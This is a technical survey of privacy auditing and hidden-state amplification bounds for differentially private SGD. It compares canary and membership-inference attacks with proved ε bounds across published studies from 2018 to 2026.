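Nasr and colleagues built a crafter and a distinguisher for each adversary and tested them on the datasets MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Purchase (records of which of 600 products each of 18,000 shoppers had bought). They trained small networks with a proven ε of 1, 2, 4 or 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and ran about 1,000 trials in most settings.

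| Adversary | Sees | Inserts | Other records | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Outputs of the final model | An ordinary record | Natural | 0.31 at ε = 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| Planted record | Final model | A malicious record | Natural | About a tenth of the proved ε |
| Planted record, visible training | All intermediate models | A malicious record | Natural | 0.25 at ε = 2 (Purchase) |
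| Changing record | All intermediate models | A new malicious record at every step | Natural | 0.37 at ε = 2 (Purchase) |
| Chosen gradient | All intermediate models | A malicious gradient | Natural | 0.3 at ε = 1 |
| Chosen dataset | Every noisy update | A malicious gradient | Malicious | 3.6 at ε = 4 |

The API adversary adds a random record from the same source as the rest of the data, then checks whether the trained model's loss on it is unusually low. On MNIST, this attack did no better than chance, perhaps because the digits are so alike that one more hardly changes the model. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, it flagged 1.7 percent of the models trained on the record and 0.2 percent of those that were not. Calculated directly from these rates, ε is about 2.1. Correcting for the limited number of trials lowers this estimate to 0.31, which accounts for most of the gap between 2.1 and the published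 figure.

To create a record whose presence in the training data is easier to detect, the crafter trains shadow models, which imitate the target model by using the same settings on similar data. It then repeatedly adjusts an ordinary record to raise the shadow models' loss. The resulting record is unlike anything the model would otherwise learn, so training on it changes the model more noticeably. Using these records raised the lower bound on all three datasets.

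The same attacker did only slightly better when given every intermediate model. Nasr and colleagues inferred that the final model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence. But their distinguisher used only the average or maximum of the planted record's loss across steps, which discards most of the information in thousands of updates. The small improvement therefore reflects the choice of distinguisher as much as the value of seeing the intermediate models.

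The adversary with a changing record makes better use of the same access. It fixes one query record, which never enters the training data, and designs a new record for each step. It simulates a training step on a candidate record and adjusts the candidate to maximize the resulting change in the query record's loss. On Purchase at ε = 2, the lower bound rose from 0.25 to 0.37.

The chosen-gradient adversary inserts gradients directly instead of records. DP-SGD clips and adds noise to any gradient it receives, so the privacy proof holds even if no real record produced the gradient. The crafter watches the early steps, picks the 2n parameters that have moved least, and inserts a gradient that pushes half of them up and half down by C/√(2n) each. The gradient's length is exactly C, so clipping doesn't change it. The distinguisher looks for this pattern in the parameter changes and combines the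 evidence from all the steps. When the proved ε was 1, this attack gave a lower bound of 0.3, and the gap between the two widened as the proved ε increased.

### Why the chosen dataset comes so close to the bound

When a watermark enters a batch, it has to stand out against two kinds of variation. One is the Gaussian noise that the trainer adds. The other comes from the remaining records, whose gradients also have some component along the watermark, and this component changes as different records enter the batch. Suppose that, in units of C, the noise has standard deviation σ and the other gradients contribute roughly Gaussian variation with standard deviation τ. If the watermark is in every batch, the distinguisher must tell N(0, σ² + τ²) from N(1, σ² + τ²), and a single step has

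μ = 1/√(σ² + τ²)

instead of 1/σ. In the earlier example of 100 full-batch steps with σ = 10, adding independent variation of τ = 10 at each step would lower μ from 1 to 0.71, and ε from 4.38 to about 2.9. The standard adversary avoids this loss by subtracting the other gradients. The chosen-gradient distinguisher does not subtract anything, and simply hopes that the parameters it picked are quiet.

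The chosen dataset makes τ zero. The crafter draws random inputs and labels each one with the initial model's output. The model then has zero error on these records, which makes their gradients zero. The noise in the first update would change the model and make its predictions wrong, so the crafter sets the learning rate to zero to keep the model fixed. Nobody would train this way, but the privacy guarantee covers every learning rate.

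This attack gave a lower bound of 3.6 on ε, compared with a proved upper bound of 4. Some of the gap probably comes from the upper bound, which Nasr and colleagues computed with Rényi accounting, a method that overstates ε. They acknowledged that theory already implied tightness in this extreme case. They ran the attack mainly as a check, because a method that could not reach the bound even when the adversary had every power would be useless for measuring weaker adversaries. But the check covers only the watermark distinguisher. The four weaker adversaries used loss-based distinguishers, and no comparable check shows how close those come to the best possible attack.

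A learning rate of zero also makes the intermediate models identical, so they reveal nothing, and the attack works only if the adversary sees the noisy gradients. An adversary who saw only the final model would learn nothing from this run, so the attack cannot show that the bound is exact for a released model.

### Where the 2021 conclusions outran the figures

Nasr and colleagues called the chosen-gradient result at a proved ε of 1 "almost tight", although the attack reached only 0.3. They also described the malicious dataset as only marginally more effective than an attack on natural data. The reported figures do not support this, since the chosen gradient reached 30 percent of the bound in one setting and the chosen dataset reached 90 percent in another. Because they considered the difference small, they advised theorists that assuming a natural dataset was unlikely to improve the bound.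 In 2023, Nasr and a largely different group of colleagues summarised the earlier chosen-gradient result on CIFAR-10 as a lower bound below 1 at a proved ε of 8, and called the gap noticeable.

The comparison between the two attacks is also uneven because the chosen dataset had a million trials and the other attacks had 1,000. As a rough guide, the best possible attack on a Gaussian mechanism whose true ε is 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ would typically certify an ε of about 1.3 by the direct formula, using 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without it. With a million of each, the same attack would certify about 3.1. Subsampled DP-SGD does not follow a Gaussian curve exactly, but the example shows roughly how much the number of trials matters. Much of the apparent advantage of a malicious dataset may have come from the extra trials. At a proved ε of 10, the other five adversaries could not have exceeded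 the 5.60 ceiling for 1,000 trials, however strong their attacks were.

So the advice about natural datasets might have been right, even though the evidence for it was poor. Finding out required an audit that yielded more information from fewer runs.

### Two readings of a weak attack

Nasr and colleagues give two possible explanations for an attack that reaches an ε of 0.31 when the proof allows 4. The proof may be pessimistic and the adversary able to learn very little, or the attack may be poor and a better one would learn more. The audit establishes that the true ε for this adversary is at least 0.31, and the proof establishes that it is at most 4, but neither shows which end of that range it is closer to.

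Jagielski and colleagues had already tried a standard poisoning attack, which stamps a small pattern onto some training images and changes their labels, on models trained with clipping but no noise. Such training has no finite proved ε, yet the attack never certified a lower bound on ε above 0.11. The bound was low because the attack relied on large gradients, which clipping shrinks, so it was not evidence that clipping alone protects privacy. They replaced the attack with one that pushes the model in the direction where ordinary data vary least, so that even a clipped gradient stands out. Without noise, and with the same starting parameters in every run, the new attack distinguished the models perfectly and certified a lower bound of 4.54, the highest that 500 trials could certify.

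Other experiments by Jagielski and colleagues show that an attack's result can depend heavily on the model's starting parameters. With a proved ε of 4 and a clipping threshold of 0.5, the attack's lower bound on ε for clothing images was 0.89 when every run started from the same parameters, but 0.02 when the starting parameters varied widely. Random starting points may protect records from an attacker who doesn't know them, or they may only confuse this test, which compares the finished model's output with a fixed threshold. Jagielski and colleagues left the effect for theorists to investigate. They also warned against trying to measure privacy definitively by experiment, since nobody can anticipate every future attack.

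Nasr and colleagues attributed the API result to a weak attack, because an adversary with all the powers can reach the bound. That shows the bound is exact for the adversary with all the powers, but a better API attack may not exist. The API adversary cannot choose gradients or see updates, and reaching the bound may require those powers. Whether the bound can be reached has to be settled separately for each adversary.

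In their conclusion, however, they argue that the gap for an adversary who can only plant records is so large that better attacks are unlikely to close it completely. That may well be true, but the size of a gap is weak evidence about its cause, as the 0.11 for training without noise shows. Better attacks have since closed much of the gap in one black-box setting. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose the initial parameters and reached lower bounds of about 7 at a proved ε of 10.

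A proved privacy bound is exact for a given adversary if an attack by that adversary reaches it, and pessimistic if a smaller bound can be proved for the same adversary. When an attack falls short of the bound and no smaller bound has been proved, the true leakage is unknown.

### Near-tight audits on ordinary data

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested whether an adversary needs a malicious dataset to reach the bound. Their adversary could still choose a gradient and see the updates, but they used natural data and networks that people might want to use. The main one was a Wide ResNet, an image classifier that reached about 79 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared with at most 59 percent for the CIFAR-10 models of 2021.

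The canary is a gradient of length C that is zero in every coordinate but one. Other records' gradients add little to that coordinate because the network has so many parameters. With a million parameters, a gradient of length C has a typical size of C/1,000 in any one coordinate, and 4,096 such gradients with independent signs would add up to about 0.06C, far less than the trainer's noise. (Real gradients share some common direction, so their sum can be larger.) In high dimensions, then, other records interfere almost as little as they would in the malicious dataset, and the adversary doesn't have to build one. Constant and random canary gradients worked almost as well.

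At each step the auditor forms one noisy gradient sum with the canary and one without, and takes the inner product of each with the canary. After rescaling, the inner products come from N(1, σ²) when the canary is included and N(0, σ²) when it is not. A training run of 2,500 steps therefore gives thousands of observations, and the audit needs only two runs. The older method got one observation from each trained model.

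The observations show how much a single step leaks. To estimate leakage over the entire run, the auditor converts the single-step lower bound into an equivalent amount of Gaussian noise and composes it over all the steps, using the numerical accountant to include subsampling. The auditor therefore measures leakage only at individual steps and derives the total from theorems. This is a legitimate way to estimate leakage to an adversary who sees every update, because composition is exact for that adversary. The audit would miss errors in the parts it takes from theory, however, and Nasr and colleagues note that it would probably miss a bug in how the trainer samples batches.

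The table gives lower bounds at 95 percent confidence, based on Clopper–Pearson intervals. The last column gives the results of the older direct formula for the Wide ResNet.

| Proved ε | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, smaller network | Purchase | Random pixels and labels | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, direct formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.34 | 3.54 | 3.14 | 1.37 |
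| 8 | 5.80 | 6.12 | 6.40 | 7.14 | 3.63 |
| 16 | 11.14 | 12.08 | 12.42 | 13.14 | 5.25 |

The Gaussian method recovered between 70 and 89 percent of the proved ε. A Bayesian interval, which has a different statistical interpretation, gave 86 to 95 percent. "Near-tight" fairly describes at least the Bayesian figures. The lower bounds hardly depend on the data, and even random pixels with random labels gave similar results. This contradicts Lu and colleagues' earlier suggestion that leakage varies with the dataset even when the adversary sees every update.

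The last column helps explain the disappointing chosen-gradient results of 2021. At ε = 4, for the same kind of attack on the same network, the direct formula gives 1.37 and the Gaussian method gives 3.40, so most of the improvement came from the change in statistical method. The intervals deserve some caution because they were not corrected for the search over thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* lists both the 2021 and the 2023 audits among those with invalid intervals.

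A near-tight audit is also much better at finding bugs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately put bugs in their own code while still claiming ε = 1.27 for a single step. When they clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, every method detected a violation, but the older methods estimated ε at below 10 and the Gaussian method estimated it at above 35. Adding too little noise is harder to detect. The Gaussian method caught this bug when the true ε was 1.57, while the older methods still missed it at 2.17, well above the claimed value.

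### What happens without chosen gradients or visible updates

Natural data has been ruled out as a source of protection, so the remaining candidates are limits on the two powers that the adversary kept. Nasr and colleagues first removed the power to choose gradients directly. The adversary still saw every update, but had to supply an actual input at each step, and the network computed the gradient from it. The researchers tried mislabelled images, blank images and adversarial examples (images altered to mislead the model). An input designed for the attack did significantly better than any of these. To make it, the adversary estimates the average gradient from similar data and adjusts an image until its gradient is nearly perpendicular to that average.

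With the Wide ResNet, the lower bounds were close to the proved ε for values below 10, but with the smaller network on CIFAR-10 they were far below it. If the Wide ResNet result holds up, it undercuts the main recommendation of 2021, that theorists should look for better bounds by assuming the adversary can change only records and not gradients. For some networks, that assumption would improve the bounds very little as long as the adversary can still see the updates.

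This result may not hold for the full training run, however. The auditors used only the first 250 of 2,500 steps because these gave a higher ε than the full run did. An adversary who sees all 2,500 steps cannot learn less than one who sees 250, so the higher figure makes sense only if the audit estimates an average leakage per step and extends it to the whole run. That would assume late steps leak as much as early ones, but the paper's own measurements on CIFAR-10 show the attack weakening as training goes on. The near-tight figures would then describe the early part of training and overstate the leakage of the complete run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* counts visible updates with input canaries among the settings where audits are not yet tight.

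Also hiding the updates from the adversary had a much greater effect. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled image in the data and 1,000 without it, all with a proven ε of 8, and looked only at each final model's confidence on that image. The best lower bound was about 1.6, for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The other networks and datasets gave much lower bounds, and the random data gave no positive bound.

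Hiding the updates was one of several changes between the experiment with a chosen gradient, where the estimate was around 7, and the one where it fell to 1.6. The image now stayed the same throughout training, whereas the stronger attacker could design a new one for each step. It also entered batches only by chance, so subsampling affected the scores directly. Nasr and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of subsampling on the estimate from the effect of hiding the updates. The networks that gave the lowest estimates had also learned least. They may have kept little trace of the canary, or loss may be a poor way to look for it in a badly trained model.

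## Proofs for convex losses when only the final model is released

For convex losses, there are proofs of a smaller privacy bound when only the final model is released. These proofs show that hiding the intermediate models protects a record, which weak attacks on the final model cannot show. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues introduced the idea behind them in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018). In their setting, each training step processes one record and adds fresh noise. Later steps do not use that record, but their noise further masks its effect from an adversary who sees only the final model.

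### The contraction condition

Later noise helps only if training does not magnify the trace in the meantime. Write ψ(w) for the parameters that a step produces from w before adding noise. The step is a contraction if, for every pair of parameter vectors w and w′,

‖ψ(w) − ψ(w′)‖ ≤ ‖w − w′‖,

so that it never moves two models further apart. A gradient step is a contraction when the loss is convex and β-smooth (the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved) and the learning rate η is at most 2/β. Both models then slide down the same bowl, and the limit on η stops them from overshooting the bottom too far. On a non-convex loss, two models on either side of a ridge slide apart.

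The theorem of Feldman and colleagues compares two runs whose updates at step t differ by at most sₜ, which is zero whenever the step does not use the tested record. Choose numbers a₁, …, a_T so that a₁ + … + aₜ never exceeds s₁ + … + sₜ, and the two totals are equal at the end. If every update is a contraction and every step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation v to each parameter, then the final models X and X′ of the two runs satisfy

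D_α(X, X′) ≤ (α/2v²) · (a₁² + … + a_T²).

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α, which Rényi accounting adds up. For two Gaussians whose means are μ standard deviations apart, it equals αμ²/2, so the bound equals the divergence between two such Gaussians with μ² = (a₁² + … + a_T²)/v².

Each s is a displacement that a record introduces, and each a is the part of the accumulated displacement that one step's Gaussian noise absorbs. Absorbing a adds αa²/(2v²) to the bound on the Rényi divergence, and a contraction never enlarges the part that remains. A record that the trainer uses once introduces a single displacement s. Absorbing it in one step adds a term proportional to s², but absorbing it in equal parts over k steps reduces s² to k · (s/k)² = s²/k. If k noisy steps follow the record's own step, the displacement can be spread over k + 1 steps, so μ falls from 1/σ to 1/(σ√(k + 1)).

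The benefit depends on a record's position. In one pass over n records, the first record's Rényi divergence is 1/n of the last record's, and the last record gets no amplification. Feldman and colleagues suggest ending the pass with public records, which need no protection, or stopping at a random step. If the noise is large enough, random stopping reduces every record's divergence to the order of (ln n)/n of a single step's. The order of the records can be fixed and public, whereas subsampling requires the trainer to keep batch membership secret.

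### A parameter that shrinks by a tenth at every step

Suppose the model has one parameter, and each step multiplies it by 0.9 and adds noise. We measure distances in units of the largest move that one record can cause, and σ is the standard deviation of each step's noise in those units. The trainer uses the record once, which displaces the parameter by one unit in the worst case. After k further steps, this displacement has shrunk to 0.9ᵏ, and the accumulated noise has variance σ²(1 + 0.81 + … + 0.81ᵏ). Dividing the displacement by the standard deviation of the accumulated noise gives μ. The last column shows the result when the steps add noise without shrinking the parameter.

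| Further steps | Displacement left | Accumulated noise | μ | μ without shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ | 1/σ | 1/σ |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.94σ | 0.30/σ | 0.41/σ |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.18σ | 0.16/σ | 0.30/σ |
| 20 | 0.12 | 2.28σ | 0.053/σ | 0.22/σ |
| 50 | 0.005 | 2.29σ | 0.002/σ | 0.14/σ |

With σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, twenty further steps reduce ε from 4.38 to about 0.17. Most of this improvement comes from the shrinking displacement rather than from accumulated noise, because the noise from earlier steps shrinks too and the total soon stops growing. The last column matches the general theorem exactly, because steps that leave distances unchanged are the worst case the theorem allows.

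Most training uses a record many times. If every step uses it, the displacements add up to at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while the noise approaches 2.29σ, so μ never exceeds √19/σ, or about 4.36/σ. The ordinary bound for t steps, √t/σ, grows without limit. In the earlier run of 100 full-batch steps with σ = 10, μ would be 0.44 instead of 1 for an adversary who sees only the final model, and ε would be about 1.7 instead of 4.38. Further training steps would not raise these values.

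None of this happens if the parameter does not shrink. The displacement after t steps is then t and the noise is σ√t, so μ = √t/σ, which is the ordinary bound. This happens with a linear loss, where the final model is the starting point plus the sum of the noisy updates. The best attack on the 100-step run needed only that sum. Linear losses are convex, so convexity alone cannot stop the bound from growing when the trainer keeps reusing a record. The proof also requires either steps that shrink distances or a limit on how far the parameters can move.

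### Bounds that stop growing

Chourasia and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved the first bound that levels off. They assumed that the loss is smooth and m-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least m in every direction. For a small enough learning rate, each step then multiplies distances by at most c = 1 − ηm. Their bound on the Rényi divergence has the form

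α · K · (1 − e^(−mηT/2)),

where T is the number of steps and K is a constant that grows as m shrinks. It applies only when every step uses the whole dataset, which is expensive.

The obvious extension to smaller batches replaces the dataset size n in the constant with the batch size b, which multiplies the limit by (n/b)². Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, found that this gives a worse bound than ordinary composition. Their own bound uses the same assumptions about the loss but also counts the noise from steps whose batch leaves the record out. It combines a convergent geometric series over past epochs with a term from the last epoch that depends on how late the record appeared in it. They illustrated the fixed-order version on 50 records in batches of two, with m = 1 and η = 0.02. For records in the first batch, the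 bound was about 25 times smaller than the one from the obvious extension. This is an easy case because c = 0.98, so the distance between two models shrinks by 40 percent every epoch.

In the same year, Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that strong convexity is unnecessary if the parameters stay in a bounded region. They assumed convex, smooth losses whose gradients are never longer than C, and a trainer who moves the parameters back to the nearest point of a convex set of diameter D after every step. (This projection is itself a contraction.) With q for the fraction of the data in each batch, the Rényi divergence is at most

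α · (q²/σ²) · min{T, Dn/(ηC)},

up to a constant factor. It grows like the ordinary bound for the first Dn/(ηC) steps and then stops.

This follows from comparing the two runs k steps before the end, when they are at most D apart whatever happened earlier. The last k steps leak new information in proportion to k, and their noise must also hide the existing distance, which adds leakage proportional to D²/k. The two terms balance at k = Dn/(ηC), which is also roughly the number of steps the record needs to push the two runs to opposite ends of the region. Altschuler and Talwar proved a lower bound of the same form, using a random walk on an interval that one record's linear loss pushes towards one end. The constant in that lower bound is 10⁻⁷, and they did not try to improve it, so the result is tight up to a constant factor in how the leakage scales but gives little idea of the actual ε.

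The bound can also take a very long time to level off. With 60,000 records, batches of 256, η = 0.1, C = 1 and D = 10, it stops growing after about 6 million steps, or 25,600 epochs. If σ = 1, the ordinary bound has passed μ = 10 by then, which is too weak to give meaningful privacy. A much larger σ would lower the plateau to a useful level, but this would only help someone who planned to train for tens of thousands of epochs. If the learning rate decays in proportion to t^(−p), with p between 0 and 1, the bound on the divergence keeps growing in proportion to T^p.

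All of these proofs use Rényi divergence, and their bounds loosen when converted to ε. Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, avoid this conversion by working directly with trade-off functions. They construct an imaginary third run that starts at some intermediate step from the parameters of one real run, follows a weighted mixture of the two runs' updates, and ends at the parameters of the other real run. Each shift from one run towards the other contributes a small Gaussian term, the squares of these terms add, and the best choice of weights gives the bound.

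For full batches and m-strongly convex, smooth losses, the result is

μ = (1/σ) · √[ (1 − cᵗ)/(1 + cᵗ) · (1 + c)/(1 − c) ].

This bound is exact for learning rates up to 2/(β + m), because a quadratic loss attains it. The shrinking parameter above is such a case, and the formula gives its limit of √19/σ when c = 0.9. For losses on a bounded region that are convex but not strongly convex, the bound levels off at about twice the value the ordinary bound reaches after Dn/(ηC) steps, so it becomes the tighter of the two only after about 4Dn/(ηC) steps.

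A factor of c = 0.9 is optimistic. If m = 0.01 and η = 0.1, then c = 0.999, and after 1,000 steps the exact formula gives μ = 30.4/σ where composition gives 31.6/σ, so hiding the intermediate models lowers μ by only about 4 percent. After 10,000 steps the two figures are 44.7/σ and 100/σ. As a rule of thumb, the improvement becomes noticeable once the number of steps exceeds 1/(ηm), because the influence of early steps takes about that long to fade.

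Bok and colleagues tested their bounds on logistic regression for MNIST. They used a regularisation term that makes the loss strongly convex, and processed the batches in a fixed cyclic order. The table gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Epochs | Composition | Earlier Rényi bound | Shifted interpolation | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.51 | 5.82 | 4.34 | 90.1 |
| 100 | 49.88 | 7.61 | 5.60 | 90.9 |
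| 200 | 83.83 | 9.88 | 7.58 | 91.4 |

This is the best evidence here that the constants can matter in practice, since the last bound is about a quarter lower than the previous one at a realistic number of epochs. However, the comparison with composition overstates the advantage of the hidden-state bounds. The composition column assumes an adversary who knows when each record appears, so it includes no privacy gain from subsampling. With the same noise and small Poisson-subsampled batches, an ordinary accountant would give a much smaller ε. The bound also has not levelled off after 200 epochs.

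### Proofs that weaken convexity

Without convexity, a step may push two models apart, so the instalment argument breaks down in its original form. One way round this is to rely on the noise alone. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, analysed DP-SGD with ordinary clipping and no assumption of convexity or smoothness, but with projection onto a region of diameter D. Let θ be the value of δ, at the chosen ε, for telling apart two models at opposite ends of the region after one step's noise. If a step's batch omits the record, the noise multiplies the existing δ by at most θ. If the batch includes it, which happens with probability p, the proof assumes the worst and charges the full θ. Adding these up over T steps gives

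δ ≤ pθ · (1 − [(1 − p)θ]ᵀ) / (1 − (1 − p)θ),

which converges quickly as T grows.

The drawback is that a single step's noise must largely hide the whole region. Asoodeh and Diaz plot an example with D = 3, C = 2, η = 0.01, p = 0.001 and noise of standard deviation 1 in each parameter. The largest move that any batch can cause is ηC = 0.02, so the noise's standard deviation is 50 times the largest move. In DP-SGD, where the trainer averages over the batch, this corresponds to a noise multiplier of 50 times the batch size. Even then, substituting these values with ε = 3 gives a limiting δ of about 0.0014. This is larger than p, which is at least 1/n, so δ exceeds the usual ceiling of 1/n for a dataset of any size.

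Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, kept the instalments and allowed for expansion. If the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, a step can multiply distances by at most c = 1 + ηL, whether or not the loss is convex. The noise of later steps still hides part of the old distance, but each further step counts for less, because the distance has grown by the time its noise arrives. The useful noise from all later steps adds up to at most 1/(c² − 1) times the variance of one step. On a region of diameter D, with noise of standard deviation v per step, the bound therefore cannot level off below

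μ = (D/v) · √(c² − 1).

With ηL = 0.1 this is 0.46D/v. Considering only the last addition of noise gives about D/v, so the improvement over that crude argument is at most a factor of about two. In the earlier example with batches of 256, D = 10 and σ = 1, the noise per parameter is ησC/b ≈ 0.0004. The bound would level off at a μ of nearly 12,000, so ordinary composition is better for any practical run.

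Chien and Li also relaxed the smoothness assumption. Their proof requires only that the gradient be Hölder continuous, meaning that it changes by at most L‖w − w′‖^λ for some λ between 0 and 1. They estimated L for a small two-layer network at several values of λ and showed that λ < 1 can give a better bound, but they did not claim that neural networks satisfy the condition in general.

### Other training methods

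Similar bounds have begun to appear for methods other than DP-SGD. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates slopes by evaluating the loss at slightly perturbed parameters, which saves the memory needed to compute gradients. Researchers have used it to privately fine-tune language models with more than 60 billion parameters. The private version adds noise only along the directions probed at each step, so the noise cannot hide a displacement in any other direction. Chien, Chen and Li (2026), in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States*, added a small amount of noise in all directions and proved the first convergent bound for this method. For smooth, convex losses on a ball of radius R, the bound stops growing after about Rn√d/(KΔ) steps, where d is the number of parameters, K is the number of directions per step and Δ is the clipping threshold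 for the estimated slopes. For a model with a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000, so growth stops very late unless K is large. For non-convex losses, they provide a numerical accountant instead of a formula.

Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, argued that existing bounds often require strong convexity to be large or smoothness constants to be small, or else hide their constants. They studied a single pass of unclipped noisy training on regularised least squares and approximated it by a continuous random process whose distribution they could write down. This gives numbers instead of orders of magnitude, but not a guarantee, because the step from the approximation to the real algorithm's privacy rests on a conjecture that simulations support. The calculation also counts the randomness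 of the other records as part of the noise, while differential privacy treats those records as fixed and possibly known to the adversary.

A third approach adds noise only once. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, add one random linear term to the loss before training, run N steps of ordinary gradient descent and release the result. For regularised generalised linear models (a family that includes logistic regression), once N is large enough, they prove a bound on δ that falls off like a Gaussian tail as ε rises above

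ε₀ = G²/(2s²) + ln(1 + H/(nm)) + c_N.

Here G is the largest difference one record can make to the gradient, s is the standard deviation of the noise, H is the maximum curvature of one record's loss, and c_N is a correction that shrinks geometrically with N. More training therefore improves this part of the bound. The guarantee holds only if the intermediate models stay hidden, since anyone who saw the first few could subtract one update from the next and cancel the noise exactly.

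### Which assumptions ordinary network training breaks

The table summarises what the main results for noisy gradient descent require.

| Result | Convexity | Smoothness | Bounded region | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chourasia and colleagues | Strong | Yes | No | Full |
| Ye and Shokri | Strong | Yes | No | Partitioned or sampled |
| Altschuler and Talwar | Yes | Yes | Unless strongly convex | Random or cyclic |
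| Bok and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unless strongly convex | Full, random or cyclic |
| Asoodeh and Diaz | No | No | Yes | Random |
| Chien and Li | No | Hölder gradient | Yes | Full, random or cyclic |

A neural network trained in the usual way fails nearly all of these conditions. Its loss is not convex. If it uses the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, the gradient of its loss can jump, which even a Hölder condition rules out. Practitioners rarely project the parameters onto a bounded region, although they could easily start doing so.

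The convex proofs assume that gradients are short even without clipping. Altschuler and Talwar point out that clipped gradients are in general not the gradients of any convex loss, so clipping can destroy the contraction property even when the original loss is convex. Their proof does not cover adaptive step sizes, which can let an early gradient influence every later step. It also does not cover releasing an average of the parameters over several steps, which is provably less private than releasing the last model when batches come in cyclic order.

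*It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as the whole sequence of models, so some restriction on the loss is unavoidable. The convex theorems are most useful to someone who takes a network trained on public data, freezes it, and fits only a regularised logistic regression on its outputs. That loss is smooth and strongly convex if the outputs are bounded, and for generalised linear models the clipped gradients are still gradients of a convex loss. The trainer can then compute both the hidden-state bound and the ordinary one and report the smaller.

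## Neural networks when only the final model is released

The proofs for convex losses rely on training steps never pushing two models further apart, but a step on a neural network's loss can do so. Noise from later steps may then hide a record's trace less well, or not at all. When Nasr and colleagues audited final models in 2023, their best lower bound on ε was about 1.6, compared with a proved upper bound of 8. Either hiding the intermediate models protects records in networks too, or the attacks were weak. Later work has found that much of the answer depends on how the other records' gradients respond to the trace that the tested record leaves in the model.

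### A loss whose final model reveals every update

In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai constructed a loss for which hiding the intermediate models does not improve privacy. The construction starts from the best attack on visible updates, which multiplies the likelihood ratios from each step or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. An adversary who has this sum does not need the individual updates, so the final model is enough if training keeps the running sum in the parameters.

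The construction uses a single parameter, with the learning rate and the clipping threshold both set to 1. Annamalai specifies the gradient instead of the loss, which is enough because in one dimension almost any function is the slope of some loss. The tested record is 1, and all other records are 0. After each step, the parameter is the running sum, stored as a multiple of 10, plus a small remainder. The remainder is the latest noise, plus 1 if the tested record was in the batch. The next gradient is computed from the parameter in four operations.

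1. Round the parameter to the nearest 10. The rounded value is the running sum, and the remainder is the newest observation v.
2. Compute the log-likelihood ratio of v, which is ln[1 − q + q · exp((2v − 1)/(2σ²))].
3. Round this number to two decimal places and multiply it by 1,000, which makes it a multiple of 10.
4. Move the parameter by the result minus v, with each record in the batch contributing an equal share. If the tested record is in the batch, it also contributes its own 1.

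The trainer then adds fresh noise, as in any step of DP-SGD. Suppose σ = 1, q = 0.1 and the parameter is at 131.8. The running sum is 130, which represents 0.13, and the newest observation is 1.8. The log-likelihood ratio of this observation is about 0.24, so the batch moves the parameter by 240 − 1.8, to 370. If the tested record is absent and the noise is −0.6, the parameter ends at 369.4, which the next step splits into 370 and −0.6. After the last step, the adversary applies the same function once more to include the final observation, then divides by 1,000. Apart from rounding, the result is the statistic that an observer of every update would have computed.

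Clipping limits each gradient to length 1, so a move of 240 needs at least 240 records. In practice it needs far more, because Poisson subsampling varies the batch size. If the expected size is 1,000, a typical batch is about 3 percent too large or too small, which would change a move of 240 by almost 8 and spoil the rounding. The audit therefore used a dataset of 10 billion zeros, for which a sampling rate of 0.01 gives batches of about 100 million.

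Annamalai ran this training 5,000 times with the extra record and 5,000 times without it, and repeated the audit five times. The proved ε was 1, 2, 4 or 10, with either 100 steps at q = 0.1 or 1,024 steps at q = 0.01. The estimates matched the proved values in every setting. Some were slightly higher because Annamalai left out confidence intervals, but the proved values lay within two standard deviations. In a separate comparison at σ = 0.5, q = 0.01 and 1,024 steps, the attack's error rates followed the standard accountant's curve and were far from the curve for a linear loss, where hiding the intermediate models helps considerably at these settings.

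This rules out any theorem that guarantees a smaller ε for the final model of DP-SGD regardless of the loss. It leaves open whether such a theorem could hold for the losses people use. Annamalai gives the example of a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and suggests that such losses may have some unidentified property that protects the final model. The constructed loss depends on q and σ and makes millions of gradients respond together to the previous step's noise, so it would not arise in ordinary training.

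### A crafted gradient at every step

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) tested ordinary networks in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. Their adversary chooses the canary's gradient for every step before training starts, since the intermediate models stay hidden. The adversary also knows the data, the starting parameters and which examples are in every batch. Knowing the batches removes the effect of subsampling, which Nasr and colleagues had been unable to separate from the effect of hiding the models.

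In this attack, the adversary picks one parameter at random, inserts a canary gradient of length C along it, and measures how far that parameter has moved by the end of training. If the other records hardly affect this parameter, the canary's contributions and the noise add up, as they do with a linear loss. A canary that enters all T steps then gives μ = √T/σ, the same value as for an adversary who sees every update.

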